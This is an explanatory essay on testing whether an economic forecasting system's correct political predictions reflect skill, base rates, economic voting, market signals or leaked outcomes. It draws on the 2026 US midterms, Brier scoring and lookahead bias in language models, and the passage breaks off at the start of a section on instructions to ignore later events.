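# When an economic forecasting system predicts politics: testing for generalisation and for an understanding of human motives

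## What does the question ask, and what would count as understanding motives?

Economic forecasting estimates future growth, inflation, unemployment and similar quantities from past data. Central banks, finance ministries and investors have long used statistical models for it. In recent years they have added large neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of these can handle tasks nobody trained them for, which raises a puzzle when an economic system correctly predicts something other than the economy.

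Suppose a developer trains a system on economic series and reports so that it forecasts growth, inflation and unemployment. Someone then gives it 20 yes-or-no questions about politics: whether a coalition will survive the year, whether a finance minister will resign, whether a referendum will pass. The system gets 15 right. The case is invented, and no documented system matches it exactly, though real systems come close to parts of it. Six explanations could account for the score:

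1. Luck. Some forecasters will do well on 20 questions by guessing.
2. The dependence of politics on the economy. Voters tend to punish governments for high prices and lost jobs, so a good inflation forecast already carries information about elections.
3. Leakage. Information about the outcomes reached the system before it answered, for instance through a news article with the wrong date on it.
4. Knowledge acquired before the economic training. The system may have started out with a great deal of political history.
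5. Transferable forecasting skill. Some habits help with any subject, such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past.
6. A model of why people act. The system represents what people want, what they believe and what they are able to do, and derives their behaviour from that.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Of the 15 correct answers, eight might follow from the state of the economy, four from old political knowledge, one from a leak and two from luck, but many other splits would give the same total. Flipping a coin would get 15 or more of the 20 questions right about one time in 50. The split affects how well the system should do on the next 20 questions. If most of the correct answers came from luck, the score should fall to about ten. If most came from the state of the economy, the score should hold up as long as voters react to prices and jobs in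 the usual way, but drop on questions with little economic content, such as a vote on abortion law.

### Two kinds of system

"A system trained for economic forecasting" could be either of two quite different machines, and the six explanations are not equally plausible for both.

One is a numerical model that developers train from scratch on series of numbers. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a small one, with about a million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it first on roughly ten million artificial series, then adjusted it on further artificial series, this time simulated from standard econometric models fitted to economic data as first published. For each economic series and each month ahead, the model produces nine values that the outcome should fall below with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. It uses no text at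 any stage. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) also uses simulated data, adding data simulated from economic theory to the historical record because quarterly economic series rarely run to more than a few hundred observations.

A model like this cannot take a question about a finance minister as input. Someone first has to choose a series to represent the question, such as monthly approval ratings, and then use the model's forecast to find the probability that the series crosses some threshold. Choosing the series is itself a political judgement, and part of the credit for a correct answer belongs to it. Prior political knowledge in the model can explain very little, since the model has never processed a manifesto or a newspaper. A model of motives is also an unlikely explanation, because nothing in the inputs describes what anyone believes or wants. The remaining possible explanations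 are luck, economic dependence, some leakage and a general ability to extrapolate fluctuating series.

Even here, it matters what the system was trained on. *BISTRO* (2026) describes a numerical forecaster built by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The developers adapted an existing model that had been trained on more than 27 billion data points from energy, healthcare, finance and other fields.

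The other kind of machine is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. The two kinds are closely related mathematically, and *BISTRO* treats predicting the next word and predicting the next value of a series as the same task. For the political questions, the important difference is the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous and varied body of text and acquires a broad base of information. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower set of examples to improve its performance in one area. In reinforcement learning, another form of later training, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, without having to supply examples of the reasoning that leads to them.

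Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how sensible its probability was. The questions covered world news in general, so the system is not an economic forecaster.

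*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a case closer to the invented one. Extra training on economic problems raised a seven-billion-parameter language model's score on 300 test questions from 48.3% to 63.0%. The model also reached equilibrium more often in strategic games that the extra training had not included. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.) This may be transfer from economics to strategy, or the economic problems could have made existing knowledge easier to use, since the pretraining text very probably included a good deal of game theory.

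For a language model, all six explanations are possible, and prior knowledge is the first to check. A model whose pretraining covered decades of political journalism might have got 15 questions right before its economic training began. That earlier version is one example of a baseline, a simple rule or model whose accuracy a forecaster must beat before its success needs further explanation. Another is the rule "answer that nothing will change", which does surprisingly well on many political questions.

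### New cases, new domains and real futures

A domain is a class of questions or data with its own subject matter and statistical pattern, such as inflation or elections. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes two kinds of test that people often confuse. An out-of-sample test uses cases that were not in the training data but come from the same distribution. An out-of-domain test uses cases from a different distribution, as when an economist uses data from other villages to estimate how many people in one Indian village will take up small loans.

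In the invented case, next year's unemployment rate is an out-of-sample question, and whether the coalition survives is meant to be an out-of-domain one. For a language model, politics is outside the domain of the economic fine-tuning but within that of the pretraining. Even economic reports often discuss politics, including budgets, strikes and elections. The coalition question would be more clearly out-of-domain for a numerical model trained only on prices and output, but someone would first have to find a way to put the question to it.

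The timing of a forecast matters as much as its subject. A live forecast is recorded before the outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live forecasting the gold standard, but waiting for the outcome can take months or years, so researchers mostly rely on backtests. In a backtest, the events have already happened, and the forecaster is supposed to use only what people knew at an earlier date.

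With language models, the relevant date is usually the knowledge cutoff, after which the training data contain nothing. This date can be hard to establish. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the models for one, the answers varied, most often between October 2023 and June 2024. The developer had released the weights in April 2025, so they could contain nothing later, and the researchers tested on events from May to August of that year. If later information leaks into a backtest, it inflates the measured accuracy, an error known as lookahead bias. Fifteen correct answers in a live test are therefore stronger evidence of forecasting skill than fifteen in a backtest, even if the questions are equally hard.

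### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct answers ignores how confident a forecaster was. If the coalition survives, a system that gave it a 51% chance of survival gets the same mark as one that gave it 99%. The Brier score takes these probabilities into account. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table works through three questions for two imaginary forecasters.

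| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Bold forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition survives the year | Yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Referendum passes | No (0) | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Finance minister resigns | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.163 | | 0.327 |

Both forecasters lean the right way on two questions out of three. The cautious one scores better than the 0.25 that constant 50% answers would get, and the bold one scores considerably worse, entirely because of the referendum. On the 20 political questions, 15 correct answers would give the system a Brier score of 0.1875 if it attached 75% to each answer. If it attached 100% to each, the score would be 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

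Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the outcomes to which a forecaster assigns a 70% probability should occur. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives this standard example and distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the tendency to be more confident in answers that turn out right.

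Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster knows more but is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true rather than one in ten. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, but only narrowly (0.0085 against 0.0099). With 20 questions, calibration is almost impossible to measure, because perhaps three of them would have a probability near 70%.

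### A definition of understanding motives

None of these scores measures understanding, which needs a testable definition. A reasonable one is that a system understands motives to the extent that it correctly predicts how people's behaviour changes when their beliefs, aims or constraints change, including in combinations that were not in its training data.

If a government cuts a fuel subsidy six months before an election and petrol prices jump, past data suggest that it will lose votes. But the same economic figures could occur in different political situations. Voters might believe that the previous government signed a loan agreement that forced the cut. Most of them might care more about public debt than about petrol prices. Or a court might have barred the only serious opposition party from standing. A system that uses only the economic figures has to give the same prediction in all of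 these situations. A system with a usable model of motives should predict smaller losses in the first two, and in the third it should put more weight on low turnout, spoiled ballots and street protest.

The requirement about new combinations is meant to rule out answers from memory. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a table. In principle, such a table could pass any finite test, but it becomes implausible fairly quickly as the number of combinations grows. Ten possible beliefs, ten aims and ten constraints make only 30 items, but there are 1,000 ways of choosing one of each.

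Because the definition is stated in terms of behaviour, the same test applies to a numerical model, a language model or a human pundit, and nobody has to settle first what goes on inside them. The definition also has support in philosophy. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a tradition in which understanding lets an agent cope with new circumstances and predict what would happen if the facts were different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) likewise treats correct answers to "what if things had been different" questions as a key indicator of scientific understanding.

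Not everyone accepts that behaviour is enough to establish understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that understanding is an internal organisation that explains why a competence is robust, and that behaviour is only evidence of it. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) warns against turning criteria for understanding into tests to pass, since a model could meet them without understanding anything. These objections have some force, because correct answers support predictions about untested cases only if something about the system makes its success dependable, and the behavioural definition does not specify what that is. Still, the objections mostly call for wider and harder tests, which the definition allows. Whether predicting a choice also explains it is a separate dispute.

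The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) offers a functional definition of understanding that would fit even a philosopher's zombie, a being that behaves as people do but experiences nothing. Correct predictions about a coalition don't show whether the system making them has experiences.

Understanding motives is also different from empathy, in the sense of sharing or caring about other people's feelings. A swindler can read a victim's hopes very accurately and feel no concern for the victim. So even passing every version of the fuel-subsidy test would not be evidence that a system had goodwill towards the voters whose behaviour it predicted.

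Skill with motives also does not imply general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. A system could predict voters well and still be poor at planning or physical reasoning. A very capable general system may also misjudge an election because it has no information about what that country's voters believe.

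## How surprising are correct political predictions from an economic forecaster?

Someone who answered 20 questions by flipping a coin would get at least 15 right about 2.1% of the time, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers contain at least 15 right ones. But few people would forecast politics this way, and a score of 15 out of 20 is much less surprising against a more sensible comparison.

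A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Most coalitions survive a given year and most finance ministers keep their jobs, so "nothing will change" is a good first guess about either. Suppose that this answer is right for 65% of political questions like the 20 in the invented case. A system that gave it every time would get 15 or more right about 25% of the time, without any information about the countries involved. The better the simple rule, the less remarkable the score:

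| Accuracy of the simple rule | Chance of 15 or more right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin) | 2.1% |
| 60% | 12.6% |
| 65% | 24.5% |
| 70% | 41.6% |
| 75% | 61.7% |

The score only weakly separates a good forecaster from a simple rule. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 75% is about 14 times as likely as a coin to get exactly 15 right, but only 1.6 times as likely as a rule that is right 65% of the time. Someone who already suspected that the system was following such a rule should hardly change their mind.

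The 65% figure is an assumption, and the real one depends heavily on who wrote the questions. If a journalist picks crises already in the news, perhaps half end in some change. If the questions ask whether each of 20 stable governments will fall this month, the no-change rule is almost always right, and 15 out of 20 would be a poor score. A tester therefore has to work out the base rate from comparable past questions.

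### Selection and shared causes

Most people hear about a forecasting success only after it has happened. Suppose that 30 developers each test an economic system on 20 political questions, and that every system has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The chance that at least one system gets 15 or more right is 1 − (1 − 0.0207)^30, or about 47%. If only a developer with such a score publishes, readers see a result that had about a 1 in 50 chance for that system, but not the other systems' results. If all 30 systems followed the 65% rule, at least one would almost certainly score 15 or better.

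The same thing can happen within a single project if a developer tries 30 versions of one model, or tries politics, sport and epidemics and reports only politics. A reader who knows the number of attempts can require a higher score. If 30 systems are all guessing, the chance that at least one scores 17 or more is just under 4%, so 17 would be a reasonable threshold. If nobody knows how many attempts there were, the simplest remedy is to test the selected system on 20 new questions, because earlier luck won't improve its chances on them.

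These probabilities assume that the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. Suppose ten of the 20 questions concern individual seats in one national election, and a single swing decides all ten. A system that favours the same side in all ten seats gets either ten right or ten wrong. If it gets them right, it needs only five of the remaining ten to reach 15, which it has a 62% chance of doing by guessing. The chance of reaching 15 by luck is therefore half of 62%, or 31%, rather than 2%. The variance of the number of right answers also rises from 5 to 27.5. In that sense, the 20 questions provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

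The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a wave of this kind. According to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), the Democrats took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, in Texas, Maine, South Carolina, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and North Carolina. A system could have predicted all seven gains from one judgement, that the national swing would be strong enough. The no-change rule would have missed them all, so a rule with good average accuracy can still fail on a whole batch of questions at once.

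Forecasters know that outcomes move together, and their probabilities reflect this. In Metaculus' *Which party will control the US Congress following the 2026 midterm elections?*, 145 forecasters gave joint probabilities for the two chambers before the vote. Their answers imply an 86% chance of a Democratic House and a 38% chance of a Democratic Senate. If the two results were independent, the chance of a Democratic Senate alongside a Republican House would be about 5%. The forecasters put it at 1%.

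### How much politics the economy predicts

A system may need very little political skill to predict politics correctly, even if it isn't guessing and the questions aren't all versions of the same one. Voters tend to reward a governing party when times are good and punish it when they are bad, which political scientists call economic voting. A fundamentals model uses this tendency to forecast elections. It is usually a regression, a formula whose weights a researcher fits to past elections. Its inputs are background conditions such as growth, inflation and time in office, rather than polls of how people intend to vote.

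The Yale economist Ray Fair first published such an equation for US presidential elections in 1978, when the influence of the economy on votes was much less widely accepted than it is now. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives a recent version, which can be rearranged as:

V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

V is the Democratic percentage of the votes cast for the two main parties. The inputs are:

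- G, the annual rate of real growth per person in the first three quarters of the election year.
- P, the rate of inflation over the 15 quarters before the election.
- Z, the number of those 15 quarters in which growth per person exceeded an annual rate of 3.2%.
- I, which is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so that the economy helps or hurts the right party.
- DPER, which is 1 if a Democratic president is running again, −1 if a Republican president is, and 0 otherwise.
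- DUR, which penalises a party that has held the White House for two terms or more.
- WAR, which is zero except around the two world wars.

In an invented election, a Democratic president is stepping down after one term, growth is 2%, inflation is 4.5% and there have been four strong quarters. The constant and the incumbency term contribute 48.27 points. Growth adds 1.35, inflation subtracts 3.24 and the strong quarters add 3.17, so the predicted Democratic share is 49.5%. With inflation at 2%, it would be 51.3%. A system that could forecast inflation two years ahead would have much of what it needs to predict this election, even with no information about the candidates.

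The equation did very well in 2024. Fair's first forecast, in November 2022, relied on predicted values of the economic inputs and put the Democrats at 48.2%. His final forecast was 49.5%, and they got 49.3%. A related equation for the House of Representatives predicted 47.4%, and the actual figure was 48.7%. However, Economist Writing Every Day's *Midterms* (2026) reports that the presidential equation overestimated Donald Trump's share by 3.4 points in 2020 and has predicted the wrong winner several times.

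Fair puts the standard error at about three percentage points, so the misses are unsurprising. But an error of that size matters a great deal for yes-or-no questions. If the Democrat's predicted share is 49.5%, the chance that the Democrat wins more votes is about 43%, which is close to a coin flip. If the predicted share is 46%, the chance drops to about 9%. The economy is therefore most informative about elections when conditions are unusually good or bad, and it is seldom enough to predict the winner of a close contest.

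Other economists and political scientists have chosen different inputs. Douglas Hibbs's "Bread and Peace" model of 2000 uses only the growth of real disposable income per person over the presidential term, with more weight on recent quarters, and American military deaths in foreign wars. Michael Lewis-Beck and various colleagues combine the economy with the leader's popularity. *The political economy model presidential forecast for 2024* (2024) predicts the governing party's vote from economic growth and presidential popularity. The model forecast Joe Biden's victory before the 2020 election, and in late August 2024 it forecast a very close race.

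In *Political economy models and UK election forecasting*, Kenny and Lewis-Beck fitted a model to UK general elections since 1955, using economic performance, approval of the prime minister, and the number of terms in office as predictors. Before the 2024 election, the model correctly forecast a Conservative defeat of historic proportions.

The approach has also spread beyond rich democracies. In *Election forecasting*, Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues (2025) surveyed models of this type for the US, the UK, Mexico and Ghana. They defend the models' accuracy and also value forecasts that come early and rest on few, visible inputs. They chose Mexico and Ghana, which researchers have forecast less often, to show both the potential and the difficulties. One difficulty is the small number of elections. Ghana held nine presidential elections between 1992 and 2024, which is very little data for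 fitting even three weights. If the invented system's 20 questions came mostly from countries like this, a tester could estimate only roughly how well the economy alone should have predicted the political outcomes.

Approval ratings complicate the comparison because the economy influences them, but they aren't economic data. The economist Robert Gordon models the process as a chain in which economic indicators affect consumer sentiment, both affect presidential approval, and approval affects votes. For every election since 1956, he measures the difference between the actual and predicted figures at each step. A purely economic forecaster has data only on the first step, so it misses later influences such as a scandal or a popular war.

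The first link may also be changing in strength. In a passage from the 2024 campaign that Economist Writing Every Day quotes, the statistician Andrew Gelman found that economic conditions seemed to matter only when a sitting president was running again. He also found that the effect had shrunk as the electorate became more polarised, which left fewer swing voters whom the economy could sway.

### The US midterms of November 2026

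On 3 November 2026, President Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress while the economy was growing fast. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won the House vote by 56% to 42%. When it was published, they had flipped 47 Republican seats and were leading in two more, which would bring their total to 260. A few weeks later, the government put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, the fastest in three years.

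Nobody had the 4.3% figure on election day. According to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), the earlier estimate was 3.4%, and the revision came out on 25 November. A backtest that used the 4.3% figure would therefore give the system information that wasn't yet available. In this case, the revised figure would have made the forecast worse, because growth was the input that pointed to the wrong result.

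Fair's equations can be used to estimate the size of the effect. On the figures then available, growth averaged about 2.7% over the first three quarters of 2026, including 2.5% in the first and 2.2% in the second (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026). In the presidential equation, that average adds 1.8 points for the president's party. This estimate ignores population growth, and it is an upper limit because Fair's House equation uses the same inputs with smaller effects. The later revision would have added another 0.2 points, and possibly 0.8 more if it made the third quarter count as "strong".

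Inflation moved the prediction in the right direction, but the equation gives it too little weight to explain the result. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). Compared with inflation of 2%, the extra 1.7 points would lower the vote share of the president's party by about 1.2 points, again using the presidential weight. The Democratic share of the two-party House vote rose from 48.7% in 2024 to about 57%. On the eve of the election, Fair's model gave the Democrats only a 60% chance of taking the House, the lowest among the models that Economist Writing Every Day follows, because growth outweighed inflation.

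The history of midterms was a much better guide. The Center for Political Studies' *Prospects for the 2026 Congressional Elections* shows that the president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. The smallest of those losses was four seats, and the average change over all 20 elections was a loss of 25. The Republicans held about 218 seats, the bare minimum for a majority, so a loss of even four seats would cost them the House. The base rate alone therefore gave the Democrats about a 90% chance of winning it. Traders on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events, put the chance at 91%.

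| Method | Forecast for the House |
|---|---|
| Usual midterm loss, 1946 to 2022 | Republicans lose about 25 seats; 90% chance of a Democratic majority |
| Growth and inflation (Fair) | 60% chance of a Democratic majority |
| Income growth, approval and seats held (Masket, May) | Republicans lose 46 seats |
| Income change and approval (Lewis-Beck and Tien, February) | Republicans lose 49 seats |
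| Kalshi prices, eve of the election | 91% chance of a Democratic majority |
| Result | Democrats flip 47 to 49 seats |

The two seat forecasts that came closest both used income rather than output, and the two measures differed widely in 2026. The political scientist Seth Masket found that real disposable income had grown by only 0.4% over the year when he made his forecast, which Political Wire's *Economic fundamentals point to big blue wave* (2026) quotes. Wages were also weak by the autumn. The economics newsletter econjared reported in *October Inflation Comes in Warm* (2026) that real hourly earnings had been lower than a year earlier for seven months in a row. Economic data therefore predicted either a close fight for the House or heavy Republican losses, depending on the series used, and it is much easier to pick the right series after the election.

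It would also be a mistake to give income most of the credit. On his blog smotus, Masket published the formula:

seat change = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × House seats held

With income growth of 0.4%, approval of 39% and 218 seats, the predicted loss is about 45 seats. If income had grown by 3%, it would still have been about 31. Most of the forecast comes from the president's unpopularity and the usual midterm penalty, and a system trained only on economic series would have no data on either.

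In Masket's data, the economy was a poor guide to the 2022 midterms. Americans lost more purchasing power that year than in any other midterm year he studied, yet Biden's Democrats lost fewer than ten House seats. Masket mentions two common explanations, neither of which would appear in an economic series. One is that Trump made himself the subject of the campaign, and the other is that voters were reacting to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion.

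Voters' beliefs about who caused the price rises may matter too. The Los Angeles Times article describes an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters in 2026, in which about two-thirds said that Trump's policies had fuelled inflation. Only about half of voters had said the same of Biden's policies in 2022. These answers are weak evidence of what caused people's votes, since someone who already dislikes a president will readily blame him for prices. Still, if blame did affect votes, a forecaster who understood voters' motives well enough to predict it should be more accurate than a model that uses prices alone. A correct prediction of the House or Senate result would not show that a system had this understanding, because the base rate was enough to predict the House result, and a guess that the wave would be large was enough for the Senate.

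### Political expectations inside economic data

Politics also affects the economy, which gives an economic forecaster another easy way to predict politics correctly. Governments set taxes, tariffs and spending, so when investors expect a change of government, they buy and sell accordingly, and prices move before the vote. If a system's inputs include share prices, bond yields or exchange rates, those inputs already reflect investors' political forecasts.

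It is hard to measure how the winner of an election affects markets, because good economic news can raise both share prices and a president's chances of re-election. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) studied election day in 2004, when flawed exit polls misled traders about who was winning until the vote count corrected them. Expectations about the winner changed sharply within hours, while the underlying economy stayed the same. Price movements showed that traders expected higher share prices, interest rates and oil prices, and a stronger dollar, under George W. Bush than under John Kerry. Using betting odds for presidential elections back to 1880, the paper also estimated that electing a Republican president raises share prices by 2% to 3%.

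*Minute-by-Minute* (2024) found a correlation of 0.92 between an index of the dollar and the odds on PredictIt, a US betting site, on election night in 2020. That is high, but two series that each drift in one direction over a single night will correlate strongly even if they are only loosely linked. On ordinary days the signal is much fainter. *Election Probabilities and the Treasury Yield Curve* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) found that during the 2024 campaign, a rise of ten percentage points in Trump's chances went with an increase of only about 0.02 percentage points in the gap between ten-year and two-year US government bond yields. Many unrelated events move that gap by more. A system would probably need prices from several markets to infer a useful political forecast weeks before an election.

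Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* tries to extract an election forecast from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a given date, and it costs more when traders expect bigger price swings. Saiegh compared options that covered the election with options that didn't, and converted the difference in expected swings into a probability that the challenger would win. In his worked example, expected annual swings of 20% and 18% give a probability of 53%. On the eve of the election, the method gave Trump a 57.7% chance of winning, compared with 62.7% on Polymarket, an international betting site, and 43% from The Economist's model.

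Saiegh concludes that options did best, partly because their 57.7% probability of a Trump win is so close to his 58% share of the electoral votes. That comparison is mistaken, because a probability of winning and a share of the electoral votes are different quantities that needn't match. Since Trump won, the final options forecast has a Brier score of 0.179, which is worse than Polymarket's 0.140 and better than The Economist's 0.325. A deeper problem is that a large expected price swing shows that traders think the result will matter and aren't sure of it, which would also be true if they leaned towards Kamala Harris. The study makes it plausible that stock options contain political information, but it's weak evidence that anyone can use them to predict the winner.

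Expectations about politics, or about its economic effect, can also be wrong. Saiegh recounts that before the 2016 election investors expected American shares to fall by about 11% if Trump won. Futures plunged on election night, but the market closed higher the next day. In 2026 shares rose on the day after the Democratic victory, although the historical pattern might have suggested a fall. A system that had learned the old pattern could infer the wrong winner from share prices.

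Surveys also bring politics into economic data. A company that reports its investment plans has already made a guess about next year's taxes and tariffs. Professional forecasters have political leanings too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) cites research by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, who found that Republican-affiliated economists make higher and less accurate growth forecasts when a Republican is president.

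A developer can test this explanation by retraining the invented system without asset prices and surveys, then asking it the same 20 questions. If the score falls from 15 to 12, some of the original success probably came from traders' and managers' judgements in the data, though a drop of three on 20 questions could also be chance.

### Scoring against the right baselines

These explanations suggest a fairly simple test. An evaluator would compare the system with three baselines (a base-rate rule, a fundamentals regression and market prices) on the same questions and the same day, and count only the skill the system shows beyond them. The day has to match because a market price from a week later would include an extra week of news.

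A standard measure is the skill score, which is 1 minus the system's Brier score divided by the baseline's. If the invented system gave each answer a probability of 75%, its Brier score would be 0.1875, and its skill score would be 25% against a baseline that always gives 50%. A base-rate rule that is right on 13 of the 20 questions and gives each answer 65% has a Brier score of 0.2275. Against that baseline, the system's skill score falls to 18%. If market prices scored 0.17 on the same questions, the system's skill score against them would be −10%, so the prices would be the better forecasts.

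Market prices are usually the hardest of these baselines to beat. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the 2024 presidential race, scoring each one daily. Four markets without tight limits on betting had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three well-known poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Crane and Strumpf call this a decisive win, but the gap comes from a moderate difference of opinion about a single event. A constant forecast of 59% for Trump would have scored about 0.17, and a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. Kalshi's prices also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those results are far from independent.

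The markets did worse where little money was at stake. In 24 House districts, Kalshi opened betting only six days before the vote and attracted less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 in these districts, worse than the 0.192 scored by FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model. For a question about a minor coalition party in a small country, the market price may be a poor baseline or may not exist at all, so the comparison has to rely more on the base rate and the regression.

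Crane and Strumpf also used a practical version of the test, checking whether someone who believed a forecast could have made money by betting against the market. Someone who believed any of the poll-based models would have lost money on the presidential contests, roughly broken even on the Senate races and made a profit on the House districts. The advantage of this test is that it rewards a forecaster only where it disagrees with the market price and is right.

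Twenty questions are also too few because only those on which the system and the base-rate rule disagree can show which is more accurate. If the system gets 15 right and the rule gets 13, they may well have given the same answer to 16 of the questions. The comparison then depends on the other four, of which the system got three right and the rule one. If a coin toss decided which of them was right on each of those four, the system would get at least three right 31% of the time. A tester would need about 130 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 75% from one of 65% at the usual 5% significance level, and considerably more if many of the questions depended on the same election.

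With several hundred questions, an evaluator can fit a model that predicts outcomes from all three baselines together, then check whether adding the system's forecast improves the model's predictions on questions not used to fit it. This test is stricter than beating each baseline separately, because a system might beat all three just by averaging them.

The market baseline is too strict in one respect. Traders read the news, follow the personalities and think about what voters want, so their prices may already reflect a good understanding of motives. A system that reached the same understanding on its own would match the market and get a skill score of zero. A system whose inputs included asset prices or betting odds might match the market just by copying it. But if the inputs included neither, nor any text that reported them, matching the market on several hundred varied questions would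 be a considerable achievement that luck and the state of the economy would not easily explain.

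## How can the answers leak into a forecasting system?

A forecaster with access to the outcomes can beat the base rate, the regression and the market without any skill. In a backtest, those outcomes are in news archives, databases and often the system's training data. If the invented system's 20 political questions were about events in 2023, and its developer trained it in 2025, leakage alone could explain all 15 correct answers.

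Most leaks are accidental. Developers usually take some precaution, such as a date filter or an instruction to ignore later events, but it works less well than they assumed.

### Outcomes memorised in training

Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. To avoid mistaking memory for good forecasting, they chose very close elections, which social scientists commonly treat as unpredictable. They gave Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, biographies of the two leading candidates in each of 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They instructed the model to use only information from before election day. Even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

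The figure is rough because few of the 732 races were that close, but guessing would give about 50%. The model's pretraining data ended in September 2022, two months before the last of the five elections. If it could only guess at the races in that last election, its accuracy on the other four elections must have been higher still. Some answers may have leaked through the biographies, if any were written after the vote. Either way, the accuracy is not a sign of forecasting skill.

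A leak can also be subtler than a recalled result. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020, considering only information up to the call. In 6.8% of the answers, the model mentioned COVID-19, a term that did not exist at the time of the calls. Without the instruction, the share was 12.2%. A change of emphasis is harder to spot. The model mentioned pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains in 26.6% of its answers about 2020, compared with 19.7% of its answers about 2019, which used calls from 2018. In a political backtest, the equivalent might be a slightly gloomier forecast for every government that later fell.

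Economic figures leak in the same way. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for past values of economic series, giving it only the name of the series and the date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. From 1990 until then, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for GDP growth. After that, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points.

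The researchers then told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. After the model's actual training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%. That figure covers only a handful of quarters, too few to show whether the model has any skill at forecasting growth. But nobody forecasts GDP with 98% accuracy, so the earlier result must come mostly from memory.

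Lopez-Lira and colleagues also explain why a backtest can't separate the two. A trained model has parameters θ. If it had been trained only on text up to date t, it would have had different parameters, θₜ. The backtester wants the forecast θₜ would produce but can only get the one θ produces. If the training text contained the outcome, an accurate forecast from θ doesn't show whether θₜ would have forecast well or been useless. A less accurate forecast after an instruction to forget is no more informative, because the instruction may have removed the outcome's influence or the model may be imitating a forecaster who knows less.

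Answers can leak into a forecast even if the model doesn't recall any particular fact. A model trained on text up to 2007 might classify an article about the housing market as optimistic. One whose training covered the 2008 crash might classify the same article as negative, which would improve any forecast that used the classification.

Testers can avoid memorised outcomes by asking about events after the knowledge cutoff, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) finds that recall drops almost to zero at that point. But stated cutoffs are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It initially gave no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date, the 15th, although the governments had announced the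 meeting only on the 8th. The answer could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

### Instructions to ignore later events

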